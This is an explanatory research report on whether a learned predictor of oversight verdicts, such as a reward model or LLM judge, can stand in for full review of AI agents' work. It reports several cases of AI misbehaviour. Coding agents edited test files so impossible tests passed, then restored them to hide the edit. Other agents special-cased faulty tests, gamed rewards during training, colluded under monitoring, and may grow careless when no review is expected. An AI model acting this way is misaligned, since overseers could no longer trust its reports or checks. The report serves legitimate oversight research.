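# When a learned predictor of oversight verdicts can stand in for the oversight process

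## What is replaced when a model predicts an overseer's verdict?

An oversight process is the full procedure by which people or models judge an AI system's work. It can take a few seconds, as when someone picks the better of two chatbot replies, or many hours, as when an engineer reviews a large change to a company's software. The resulting judgment is the verdict, which can be a pass or fail, a score, or a preference between two outputs. Long reviews are expensive, so developers collect past verdicts and train a model, called a verdict predictor, to output the likely verdict on new work.

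Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent reports that the migration is finished and that all tests pass. A reviewer has to decide whether to accept the work. She may only read the report, or she may also ask the agent what it did with records that did not fit the new format, run the tests herself, and open the saved files to count the rows.

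The case file is the predictor's entire input, which in this example means the instructions, the agent's report and perhaps a log of its commands. New evidence is anything the review uncovers that isn't in the case file, such as the agent's admission that it skipped 312 malformed records, or a test that fails when the reviewer runs it. The predictor is trained on case files paired with verdicts. The questions, test runs and opened files that shaped those verdicts are not part of its input.

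The case file contains the sentence "all tests pass," but that doesn't establish that they do. *WorkFactory* (2026), a project that trains agents on professional tasks, includes this warning in its instructions for a model judge: "A submission's claim that it is correct is not proof." The advice is sound, but a judge can follow it only if it has evidence besides the claim.

A language model that gives verdicts is an LLM judge, whether or not it was specially trained to do so. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds. A passive judge computes its verdict only from the work and the context supplied with it. An investigating judge chooses a check, adds the result to the information it already has, and repeats this until it gives a verdict. The survey's examples of what a passive judge cannot reach are workspace files, database records and the results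 of running code, which are close to the migration case. In this report, a verdict predictor is always passive, even if the process it imitates was investigative.

Debate and recursive oversight are two proposals for strengthening oversight. In debate, models argue against each other before a judge, who may be weaker than they are. In recursive oversight, AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed a version in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* in which each trained agent helps evaluate the next.

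### From comparisons to a reward model

Verdict predictors are used in AI development mostly because of reinforcement learning, in which a system produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards outputs that earn higher rewards. When no formula for the reward exists, people can supply it directly, but in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged this "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. They then trained a neural network to predict the answers and used its output as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions.

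OpenAI extended the method to a general assistant, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a verdict predictor on the rankings. In the last step, the assistant produced 256,000 answers, and the verdict predictor, called a reward model in this role, scored every one.

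The usual way to fit one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail. The reward model gives each output a score. If output A has score *a* and output B has score *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

and the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

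loss = −log P(the output the person preferred).

Suppose two migration reports score 2.0 and 0.5. The formula turns this gap of 1.5 into a probability of about 0.82 that the reviewer prefers the first. If she does, the loss is 0.20 and training widens the gap a little. If she prefers the second, the loss is 1.70 and training narrows the gap more than four times as strongly. If reviewers choose the first report in 82 of 100 such comparisons, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.5, so the trained gap reflects how often reviewers agree.

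The absolute level of the scores has no meaning, because adding 10 to both scores in a comparison leaves the predicted probability unchanged. OpenAI therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. For example, a reviewer can prefer one failed migration to another.

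Developers can also train on verdicts about single outputs. DeepSeek did both in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and another for safety on 106,000 answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The helpfulness verdicts came from an earlier DeepSeek model rather than from people. DeepSeek had that model judge each pair four times, averaged the results, and discarded the pairs that came out close. Training a fast model to reproduce the outputs of a slower model or procedure is called distillation. *SWE-RM* (2025) comes closest to the migration example. Its training data are records of coding agents at work, labeled "resolved" or "unresolved" according to tests that the researchers ran. The finished model judges new work without running anything.

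### What a training run would cost without prediction

One of DeepSeek's training runs lasted 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, so about 5.3 million outputs needed a reward. Fixed rules supplied those rewards, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. A run of that size on work with no answer key would need about 5.3 million verdicts from another source.

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals took over an hour on average for each comparison of work from their own occupations, such as reports and spreadsheets. At that rate, 5.3 million verdicts would take about 2,700 working years. The contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds per comparison, so the same number would take about three working years. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes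 above ten dollars, and the price of one from an AI model at under a cent.

Expert review would also delay training, because DeepSeek updated the model between rounds of 8,192 outputs. To keep up, more than eight thousand experts would have to work at the same time for an hour in each of the run's 650 rounds.

The saving from predicting the early, cheap kind of verdict is easy to overstate. By the figures in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, contractors ranked between roughly 130,000 and 300,000 outputs to build a reward model that then scored 256,000 in a single run. The saving in that run was modest, but OpenAI gained more by reusing the reward model to train assistants of three sizes and to choose between versions of other models.

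Some full oversight processes can run without people. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes training a judge that investigates code, using up to 30 tool calls and up to half an hour per case, on nearly half a million such episodes. Investigation on that scale is possible when the investigator is a model and every case comes with a working environment, but often no such environment exists. According to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), checking code by running it can require separate setup for each task, while checking it by reading is lightweight but can be less reliable and can respond to style instead of function. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) nevertheless argues for judges that only read code, on the grounds that supervision, rather than data, is now the bottleneck in training coding agents.

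### Three uses of a predicted verdict

A predictor that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another. The easiest use is picking the best of several outputs. Patwardhan and colleagues sampled four attempts at each task from a model and had GPT-5, as judge, choose among them. For this use, only the order within each task matters. If a predictor scores every confident migration report too high, and all four reports are confident, the error cancels out. But if all four attempts failed, choosing among them cannot produce a good migration.

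A predictor has to meet a higher standard when it serves as a training reward. The method that DeepSeek used generates a group of outputs for one question and rewards each output by how far its score is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adopts the same method, with a language model as the source of reward for human preferences. An error common to the whole group cancels here too. But the division magnifies small gaps, so when sixteen reports are equally good, any noise in their scores becomes the entire training signal. Over thousands of steps, training also reinforces any feature that the predictor overrates, until outputs with that feature are common. The predictor's errors thus help produce outputs unlike anything in its training data, which it then has to score. Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting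 errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. DeepSeek found that more steps with preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, so it used those rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in one stage.

The third use is deciding a single case, such as whether a migration goes live tonight. Errors in the score no longer cancel, because there is no second output to compare. A Bradley-Terry score of 2.0 is no help unless someone has worked out which scores correspond to acceptable work. The decision needs a calibrated probability and a threshold that reflects how much worse it is to lose customer records than to delay a sound migration by a day. Missing facts also do the most harm in this use. If the case file does not show whether the rows arrived, the predictor can only give the pass rate for similar reports.

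When a predictor stands in for the overseer on a single decision, the developer can still use the real process. The developer can escalate a case to full review if the predictor is unsure or the stakes are high. The developer can also audit the predictor by fully reviewing randomly chosen cases whose verdicts it has also predicted, which shows how often the predicted and actual verdicts differ.

### Matching the verdict and matching the truth

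Researchers grade predictors by two standards, and results on one are weak evidence about the other. The more common standard is agreement with the oversight process. In experiments, researchers often use an expensive judge as the oversight process and treat its verdicts as the target. A judge used this way is called the gold-standard judge.

The grading model that Patwardhan and colleagues trained agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (71%). The setting favoured prediction because the experts worked from the request, the reference files and the finished deliverables, with no agent to question. Even so, the researchers do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, an automated rater matched the majority of human raters on 96.2% of criteria. Those criteria were objective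 checks, such as computed values and required fields, on which the humans themselves were nearly unanimous. Much of the gap between 66% and 96.2% therefore reflects differences in what the raters had to decide rather than better prediction.

The other standard is whether the predicted verdict is true. Suppose the reviewer accepts the migration after running the tests and seeing them pass, but no test covers the column where the agent garbled the dates. A predictor that outputs "pass" is then wrong about the migration even though it matches her verdict, and the correct output, "fail", counts as an error under the first standard.

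For pass-or-fail verdicts, the reviewers' error rate and the predictor's rate of disagreement with them limit what the predictor's own error rate can be. If reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases and the predictor disagrees with them in 4%, the predictor is wrong in between 6% and 14% of those same cases. Often nobody knows the reviewers' error rate, because measuring it would take a better process than the one in use.

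Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, got around this by using mathematics problems with known answers, which they kept out of the training signal. In their baseline experiment, a small language model judged the solutions of a more capable one, and its verdicts were the reward. The reward kept rising during training, but the share of correct solutions peaked early and then fell. Because the experiment used no predictor, the reward agreed perfectly with the oversight process throughout, even as the judge's verdicts drifted away from the truth.

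## Which parts of the process can a prediction recover in principle?

Even if a predictor only has to match the reviewer's verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct, a full review of the migration still supplies reasoning, information and an incentive. Of these, the predictor can recover only the reasoning by computing more.

Reasoning means working out what the case file already implies. If the agent's log records 48,210 rows read and 47,898 written, subtraction shows that 312 are missing. Information means facts that the case file neither contains nor implies, such as whether the dates in the new database are garbled, and no amount of computation can recover them from the file. The incentive is the effect that the prospect of questions or an inspection has on the agent's work. For example, an agent that expects someone to count the rows may count them itself before it reports. This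 effect has to occur before there is a case file to read.

Most slow judgments require both reasoning and gathering information. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) built two tasks that largely separate the two. In one, people had about four minutes to answer questions such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and could not look anything up. In the other, they had eight minutes to judge whether a politician's statement was true, and could search the web. A predictor that sees only the question is in much the same position as the people in the first task, but in the second it lacks the web pages that people found.

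A predictor may have learned general facts in training that are missing from the case file. You et al. give the example of checking whether a claimed drug dosage matches current prescribing information. A model may have learned that information, or only an outdated version of it. But training cannot provide the state of a company's database after an agent worked on it last night.

### The error that more training cannot remove

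Let X be the case file and V the verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A predictor f takes X and outputs a number f(X), and its squared loss on one case is (V − f(X))². Shalizi (2024), in *Regression*, derives a formula that splits the average loss into two parts:

E[(V − f(X))²] = E[Var(V|X)] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²]

E stands for the average over all cases. The function m(X), short for E[V|X], is the average verdict among cases with case file X, and Var(V|X) is the variance of those verdicts. For pass-or-fail verdicts, m(X) is the pass rate among those cases, and if that rate is p, the variance is p(1 − p).

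The second part, E[(m(X) − f(X))²], measures how far the predictor is from m(X). More training data, a larger model or longer reasoning can shrink it, and it reaches zero when f(X) = m(X), which makes m(X) the best possible predictor. E[Var(V|X)] does not contain f at all. It depends only on how much verdicts differ when the case file is the same, so no amount of training data lowers it. A fuller case file can. (The loss in the Bradley-Terry model splits in the same way, with entropy as the measure of spread instead of variance.)

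Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full review of 1,000 similar migration reports would pass 900 of the migrations, which are sound, and fail the other 100. A predictor that cannot tell the reports apart minimizes its average squared error by outputting 0.9 for all of them. The error is 0.01 on each sound migration and 0.81 on each bad one, which averages 0.09. Suppose also that careful reading exposes 50 of the bad migrations, because the row counts in their logs don't add up. The predictor can then output 0 for those 50 and 900/950, or about 0.947, for the other 950, which lowers the average error to about 0.047.

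Careful reading removed 0.043 of the error, which was the first predictor's distance from m(X). The remaining 0.047 is E[Var(V|X)], which someone can remove only by opening the files. One in 19 of the 950 reports describes a bad migration, and because all 950 get the same score, no threshold separates the bad migrations from the sound ones.

In Shannon's information theory, no processing of a file can increase the information it carries about a verdict. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead measures information relative to an observer with limited computing power, and by its definition computation, such as reading the file, can create usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops the idea by dividing information into structure such an observer can learn and content it cannot predict.

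Some implied facts would take an unrealistic amount of computation to work out. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an article on supervising a system that knows things its overseer doesn't, uses the example of SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input in a way nobody knows how to reverse. The scrambled output determines whether any input beginning with 111 produces it, but finding out could take an impossibly long search. If the agent provides such an input, the overseer can confirm it with a single calculation. The agent's answer is very useful to the overseer, even though in Shannon's sense the output already contained the answer.

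Whether detecting a problem takes more reasoning or more information also depends on what the case file contains. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave coding agents programming tasks with visible tests that no correct solution could pass. In three runs, an agent edited the test file so that the impossible test passed, ran the tests, and restored the file in its next step. The final files contain no trace of the edit, but a log of every command, which the agent could not alter, records it. An attentive reader can find the edit if the case file includes the log, but if it holds only the final files, that information is missing.

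### When the missing evidence is predictable

Leaving out a test or an inspection loses little accuracy if the case file makes its result nearly certain. Suppose that 99% of migrations with a certain kind of log pass when a reviewer counts the rows, and that the verdict follows the count. The variance of the verdict given that log is then 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a log where only half pass. Leaving out a check also loses little if it is unlikely to change the verdict whatever it finds. For example, if the agent's own report lists twelve tables that it failed to move, the reviewer will reject the work, and the state of the other tables hardly matters.

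*SWE-RM* gives a rough measure of how predictable test results are from a coding agent's record. Its reward model ranked a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one about 80% of the time for one coding model and 76% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. The records therefore contained a good part of the evidence that the tests supplied. It is hard to know how much of the shortfall comes from information missing from the records, because a reward model of that size may also have missed evidence that was there.

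Because variance is an average, it can be small even when some migrations fail. At a 99% pass rate, one migration in a hundred fails the count, which may be acceptable when choosing between drafts and unacceptable when the data are medical records. The prediction is also reliable only while agents behave as they did when the developer collected the verdicts, and training them against the predictor can change their behavior.

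### Averaging out the reviewers' mistakes

So far, the example has assumed that the review always reaches the right verdict. Real reviewers are inconsistent, so a predictor can improve on them.

Suppose 80% of a company's reviewers would pass a migration after making the same checks, and 20% would fail it. The panel's view is then 0.8. A single review gives either 1 or 0, and its average squared distance from 0.8 is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The average of n independent verdicts has an expected squared error of 0.16/n, a standard result that Shalizi also gives. A predictor that learns from 100 verdicts on equivalent cases can therefore get within about 0.04 of the panel's view, while a single real review typically misses it by 0.4. A predictor that was consistently off by 0.3 would have a squared error of about 0.09, which is still lower than the single review's 0.16.

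*Who Said What* (2017) tested how wrong training labels affect a neural network that classifies images of handwritten digits. When half of the labels were wrong, the network's error rate on new images rose only from 1.01% to 2.29%. With 80% wrong, it was 8.23%. Each wrong label was chosen at random from the other nine digits, so the correct digit remained the most common label for images of its kind.

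What a prediction can recover also depends on how the developer turns it into a verdict. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a simplified setting, that a model which reproduces its experts' mix of answers cannot outperform the best of them on average. A model that always picks its most likely answer can, because this amounts to a majority vote. Two chess models, trained on games between players rated no higher than 1000 and 1300 respectively, reached ratings of around 1500 when they almost always chose the most likely move. A third, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, which the paper links to less diverse data. By the same logic, a predictor that issues a pass whenever its score is above 0.5 follows the majority of reviewers, while one that turns a score of 0.8 into a pass 80% of the time, at random, reproduces their inconsistency.

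LLM judges sometimes agree with a group of people more closely than the group's own members do. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people rated 168 generated images. The automated judge's scores correlated at 0.698 with the average of the four, while each person's ratings correlated at between 0.587 and 0.657 with the average of the other three. This comparison slightly favors the judge, because an average of four ratings is steadier than an average of three. The judge agreed with individual raters about as well as another person would have. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well models can redraw scientific figures, the judge matched an individual's choice 72.4% of the time and two people matched each other 59.1% of the time, but the rate between people comes from only 154 pairs.

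Disagreement between a predictor and a reviewer can thus come from missing information, which is a real loss, or from reviewer noise, which a developer has no wish to reproduce. Writing Z for the new evidence, the variance splits again:

Var(V|X) = E[Var(V|X,Z) | X] + Var(E[V|X,Z] | X)

The first term on the right is the disagreement that would remain among reviewers who had all seen the same evidence. The second is the part of the verdict that depends on the evidence. Suppose now that, for the 950 reports that careful reading could not separate, reviewers who open the files reach the wrong verdict 10% of the time, at random. The variance is then about 0.122, of which 0.090 is noise and 0.032 is missing information. A developer cannot work out this split from the total alone, but could find it by sending the same migration to two reviewers. On these assumptions they would disagree 18% of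 the time, and half of that rate is the noise term.

### Mistakes that the reviewers share

Averaging verdicts reduces only the errors that differ between reviewers. Suppose nine reviewers are each wrong on 20% of migrations. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 2%. If all nine are wrong on the same 20%, the majority is also wrong on 20%, and adding reviewers who share those errors doesn't help. Similarly, if no reviewer checks the date column, a predictor trained on their verdicts learns to pass migrations with garbled dates, and training it on more of those verdicts makes it more confident without correcting the error.

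Most real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much evidence as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine LLM judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

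This matters for developers who take their training verdicts from a model. DeepSeek averages four verdicts from one model, which reduces the variation between runs, but any error the model makes every time still enters the training data.

Human panels can also differ consistently from one another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) uses two sets of human ratings of the same 1,600 summaries. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Both panels' average ratings were reliable, so noise does not explain the gap. A predictor that perfectly averages out one panel's inconsistencies may therefore still be useless for predicting the other's ratings.

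Formal tests for replacing people with models do not remove this problem. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical procedure for deciding when LLM labels can justifiably replace human ones. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends it to datasets in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a small panel of human labels, swaps one for the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel gets worse. This is a sensible way to test whether a model is as consistent with the panel as its human members are, but a model that has learned the panel's shared blind spot would also do very well on it.

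### What the prospect of a review changes

The variance formula takes the supply of migrations as given, but that supply can change depending on whether an agent expects a review. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) explains why with a legal example. Suppose that 98% of the people at a stadium got in without paying. A court that convicted spectators on this statistic alone would be right 98% of the time. But John, who is deciding whether to buy a ticket, knows that the court will convict him either way, so the law gives him almost no reason to pay. An equally accurate eyewitness would give him a reason to pay, because her testimony depends on what he does.

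If a predictor gives 0.947 to every report of a certain kind, the agent is in John's position, because checking the rows takes an hour and doesn't change the score. In Arbital's example, an overseer who cannot detect hidden messages that pictures may contain has to score all the pictures alike, and so cannot reward a system for leaving the messages out. The predictor still discourages faults that show in the case file, such as row counts that don't add up. Enoch and colleagues allow that incentives are more complicated for repeat offenders, whose conduct today becomes part of the record against them later. Likewise, if the developer eventually discovers an agent's hidden failures and retrains the predictor, those failures might lower the scores of the agent's future reports.

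To illustrate the loss with invented numbers, suppose agents get careless once they know nobody will open the files, so that only 800 of the 950 similar reports describe sound migrations, down from 900. The reports read exactly as before, so the predictor still outputs 0.947. Its average error over all 1,000 cases rises from 0.047 to about 0.137.

It is less clear whether AI agents respond to the prospect of review in this way. In Ghosh's experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks, usually by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case. After Ghosh added the sentence "A person will review your work and the test results afterwards" to its instructions, it cheated on 6. But an instruction not to special-case tests, which mentioned no reviewer, cut the number to 1. The announcement may therefore have worked by reminding the model of a norm rather than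 by making it expect to be caught. Ghosh notes that the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Other experiments found weaker effects. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), telling agents that someone would monitor them generally reduced collusion only slightly, and in one condition collusion increased. The agents in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) cheated slightly less when they read that a human auditor reviewed their group chat. Their chat changed more, and they posted twice as often about their own tasks, mostly to flag a contradictory test.

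The evidence on people is stronger. *Monitoring Corruption* reports a randomized experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and the gap between that estimate and the village's accounts was counted as missing expenditures. Announcing that the chance of a government audit had risen from 4% to 100% cut missing expenditures by about 8 percentage points. A model that predicted the auditors' findings from the accounts could not have had that effect unless the villages believed that auditors might still come.

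## Can a fast model reproduce a verdict that took long reasoning?

A reviewer may spend an hour adding up row counts in the migration agent's log without uncovering anything beyond the case file. A predictor can therefore match her verdict in principle, but only testing can show whether it can learn to do so in a moment.

In 2018, Evans and colleagues made an early attempt to predict judgments that take people minutes or hours. They started with a rule of thumb from the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, that AI can probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Because slow judgments are hard to collect in large numbers, they proposed collecting many quick ones and only a few slow ones, so that a model could learn when the quick judgment is a good guide to the slow one.

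In their Fermi task, volunteers judged comparisons that require rough estimation, such as whether the population of Moscow multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45 is less than 15 million. The angle is 142.5 degrees, so the product is far more than 15 million. Volunteers had 15 seconds to enter a probability, another 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. In the Politifact task, they judged politicians' statements, with limits of 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people and scored each prediction by its squared distance from the person's slow judgment.

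| Prediction | Fermi error | Politifact error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best model, trained with all the slow judgments | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best model, trained with about 3% of the slow judgments | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| The correct answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| People's average judgment, given the correct answer | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The best model cut the error of constant guessing by 29% on Fermi and by 10% on Politifact. Web research, which only the Politifact task allowed, may explain some of the difference. But the models also had less to learn from on Politifact, where the data had only about 1.5 slow judgments per statement, against 2.6 per Fermi question.

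Neither figure is much evidence about prediction from a case file, because the best model ignored the wording of the question and the identity of the person. It pooled other people's answers to the same question and extrapolated from them, so it could not predict answers to a question that nobody had answered. Language models that did read the questions overfitted, memorizing the small training set instead of learning anything general. The fourth row of the table shows that predicting a verdict differs from knowing the truth. A predictor that always gave the correct answer with full confidence did far worse than one that always gave 50%, because people hedge and are sometimes wrong.

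Evans and colleagues wrote that their dataset had "serious limitations". The slow judgments were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. They could not distinguish differences in skill among the best two-thirds of participants from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the dataset also had too little text for a model to learn which questions people find hard.

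### What newer language models recover

Several studies have compared language models with professional fact-checkers. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from late 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 claims, using PolitiFact's six-point scale. It measured macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six labels equal weight. Standard models working from memory scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, did not always score higher, and where they did, the average gain was only 0.06.

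Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim, so it may often have found the verdict there. Summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised the best model's score to 0.90, but every summary included the verdict. These models are now old. A newer one, GPT-5.4 mini, scores claims well enough to rank them, but not to decide a single one. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), its average score for how misleading a claim is rose steadily across PolitiFact's verdicts, from 0.656 for true claims to 0.918 for false ones.

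PolitiFact's journalists gather evidence, though, so their verdicts are a poor test of reasoning alone. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) removed the search by giving every judge the same packet for each of 300 claims, containing the human fact-checkers' evidence mixed with irrelevant passages. A small model that read the packet once was right on 186 claims. A majority vote of five readings, with the passages reshuffled each time, was right on 196. Replacing the single judge's decisions with those of a "Tribunal", in which some models proposed findings for and against the claim and another audited them, gave 195. Both methods used several times the computation and raised accuracy by about three percentage points. The Tribunal also overturned 4–5% of the verdicts that the judges had right.

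Discussion may help more when the participants differ. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reached better judgments by talking to each other than by pooling their separate answers, on tasks that included matching a human verdict in expert evaluation. But the deliberating panel in *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used about 7.6 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as a single judge and made 10.9 times as many model calls, which may make it too slow for training runs that need a reward before every update.

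The cleanest comparison of fast and slow judgment uses the same model for both. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compare two answers in two modes. In fast mode, its first token is the verdict, A or B. In slow mode, an extra word at the end of the prompt makes it write out its reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on three benchmarks for both modes and for Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that other developers built on the same base model and that gives a score without written reasoning.

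| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Slow mode | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |

With the same training examples, written reasoning added 6.6 points. Skywork-Reward-V2 recovers most of that without reasoning, and slightly beats slow mode on two of the benchmarks. But its developers trained it on about 20 million annotations, a thousand times as many examples as Wu and colleagues used. It is also still 5.6 points behind on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content and isn't swayed by style. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in more than the amount of data, but it suggests that a fast model can make up for missing reasoning if it is trained on a very large number of verdicts. A developer won't have that many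 when each verdict takes an expert an hour.

Wu and colleagues also built a hybrid that reasons only when the fast verdict is uncertain. It matched slow mode's average accuracy with 22.5% fewer tokens. The reduction was 39% on RewardBench, the easiest of the three benchmarks, and only 6% on JudgeBench, the hardest. All these results come from fixed benchmarks, which are an easier test than serving as the reward in training. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains a single compact judge to carry out a panel discussion, but the judge still writes the discussion out. One of its training rewards penalizes discussion that turns a correct first judgment into a wrong one.

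The grader that Patwardhan and colleagues trained agrees with experts on professional work almost as often as experts agree with each other, though experts often disagree with each other. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a similar result for business cases. Automated and human scores were within ten points of each other in 40% of assignments, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human graders. The study had only ten assignments that all three of its human graders had scored.

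A model can also match the verdict without matching the reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) broke down the arguments that models gave for their fact-checks and compared them with human fact-checkers' arguments. Only 19% of GPT-5's 158 pieces of reasoning matched the human ones, and most of the rest were well grounded but different. If a developer only needs the verdict, this may not matter on familiar cases, but two lines of reasoning that led to the same verdict there can lead to different verdicts on unfamiliar cases.

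### Iterated amplification

A model can be trained on slow verdicts only if somebody can reach them. A log of two million lines might be too much for any reviewer, however long she is given. Iterated amplification is a proposal for producing training data in such cases. The research organization Ought, which ran the Fermi and Politifact study jointly with Oxford, describes predicting slow judgments as similar to the early stages of distillation in this scheme (*Predicting Slow Judgments*, project page).

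Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out the cycle:

1. An overseer takes a question that is too hard to answer directly, such as whether the log is consistent with the agent's report, and puts easier subquestions to the current model, such as whether the counts for one table add up.
2. The overseer combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
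3. The developer trains the model to give that answer directly, without the subquestions.
4. The improved model helps the overseer with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

At first the model's answers are random, and the overseer can only answer easy questions unaided. The model learns to copy the overseer's answers, which makes it useful for slightly harder questions.

The researchers tested the scheme on five algorithmic tasks. One gives the model a permutation, a fixed rule for shuffling 64 items, and asks where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. To find where an item is after 12 shuffles, the overseer asks where it is after 6, then where an item starting from that position would be after another 6. For 13 shuffles, the overseer also looks up one more step. Once the model has learned to answer for 12 and 13 shuffles directly, the overseer can use its answers to work out 24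 to 27. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and finding the value of a variable that depends on a chain of others.

A person would have been too slow even for this, so a hand-written program served as the overseer. To use the program less, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate how it chose subquestions and combined the answers. This imitation overseer worked with copies of the main model to produce the training data. They recorded the program's decisions, trained the imitation, generated answers with it, and trained the main model on those answers, all in parallel.

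The scheme needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the real overseer, depending on the task, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. The amplified model received no answer key, but it learned nearly as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed so few queries because splitting a question in two is much easier to learn than answering it.

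The final model produces its answer directly, which is the most useful result here. The overseer's method takes 32 lookups to follow an item through 32 shuffles. The trained network processes the permutation in six layers and computes the answer in three more. It can therefore reproduce the result of a long calculation in a short, fixed amount of computation, although it may use a quite different method from the overseer's. The overseer's process adds only reasoning, because the permutation already contains all the information needed for the answer.

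These are mathematical tasks with an exact rule for splitting each question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can break down interesting real-world questions, or whether a model could learn how they do it. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, explains that the scheme would approach a model that answers like an enormous tree of people who consult one another. Reaching that limit would take a perfect predictor, which would require unlimited data, model size and training time. If some problems require a flash of insight that such a tree cannot produce, even a perfect predictor of the tree would fail on them.

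### Recursive reward modeling

The model in these experiments learned to give the assisted overseer's answer. In recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed, a separate model learns to predict the assisted overseer's verdict, and its predictions become the reward for training an agent.

Suppose a developer first trains an agent to check migration logs, a task narrow enough for a reviewer to judge alone. This agent then helps the reviewer assess a second agent, which carries out whole migrations. The developer trains a reward model on the reviewer's assisted verdicts and uses it to train the second agent. That agent can then help her assess a third, which redesigns the company's entire data system. Each round uses a new reward model to predict the reviewer's assisted verdicts on the agent being trained. If the helping agent opens files or runs tests for her, its findings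 are new evidence that a reward model given only the case file does not receive.

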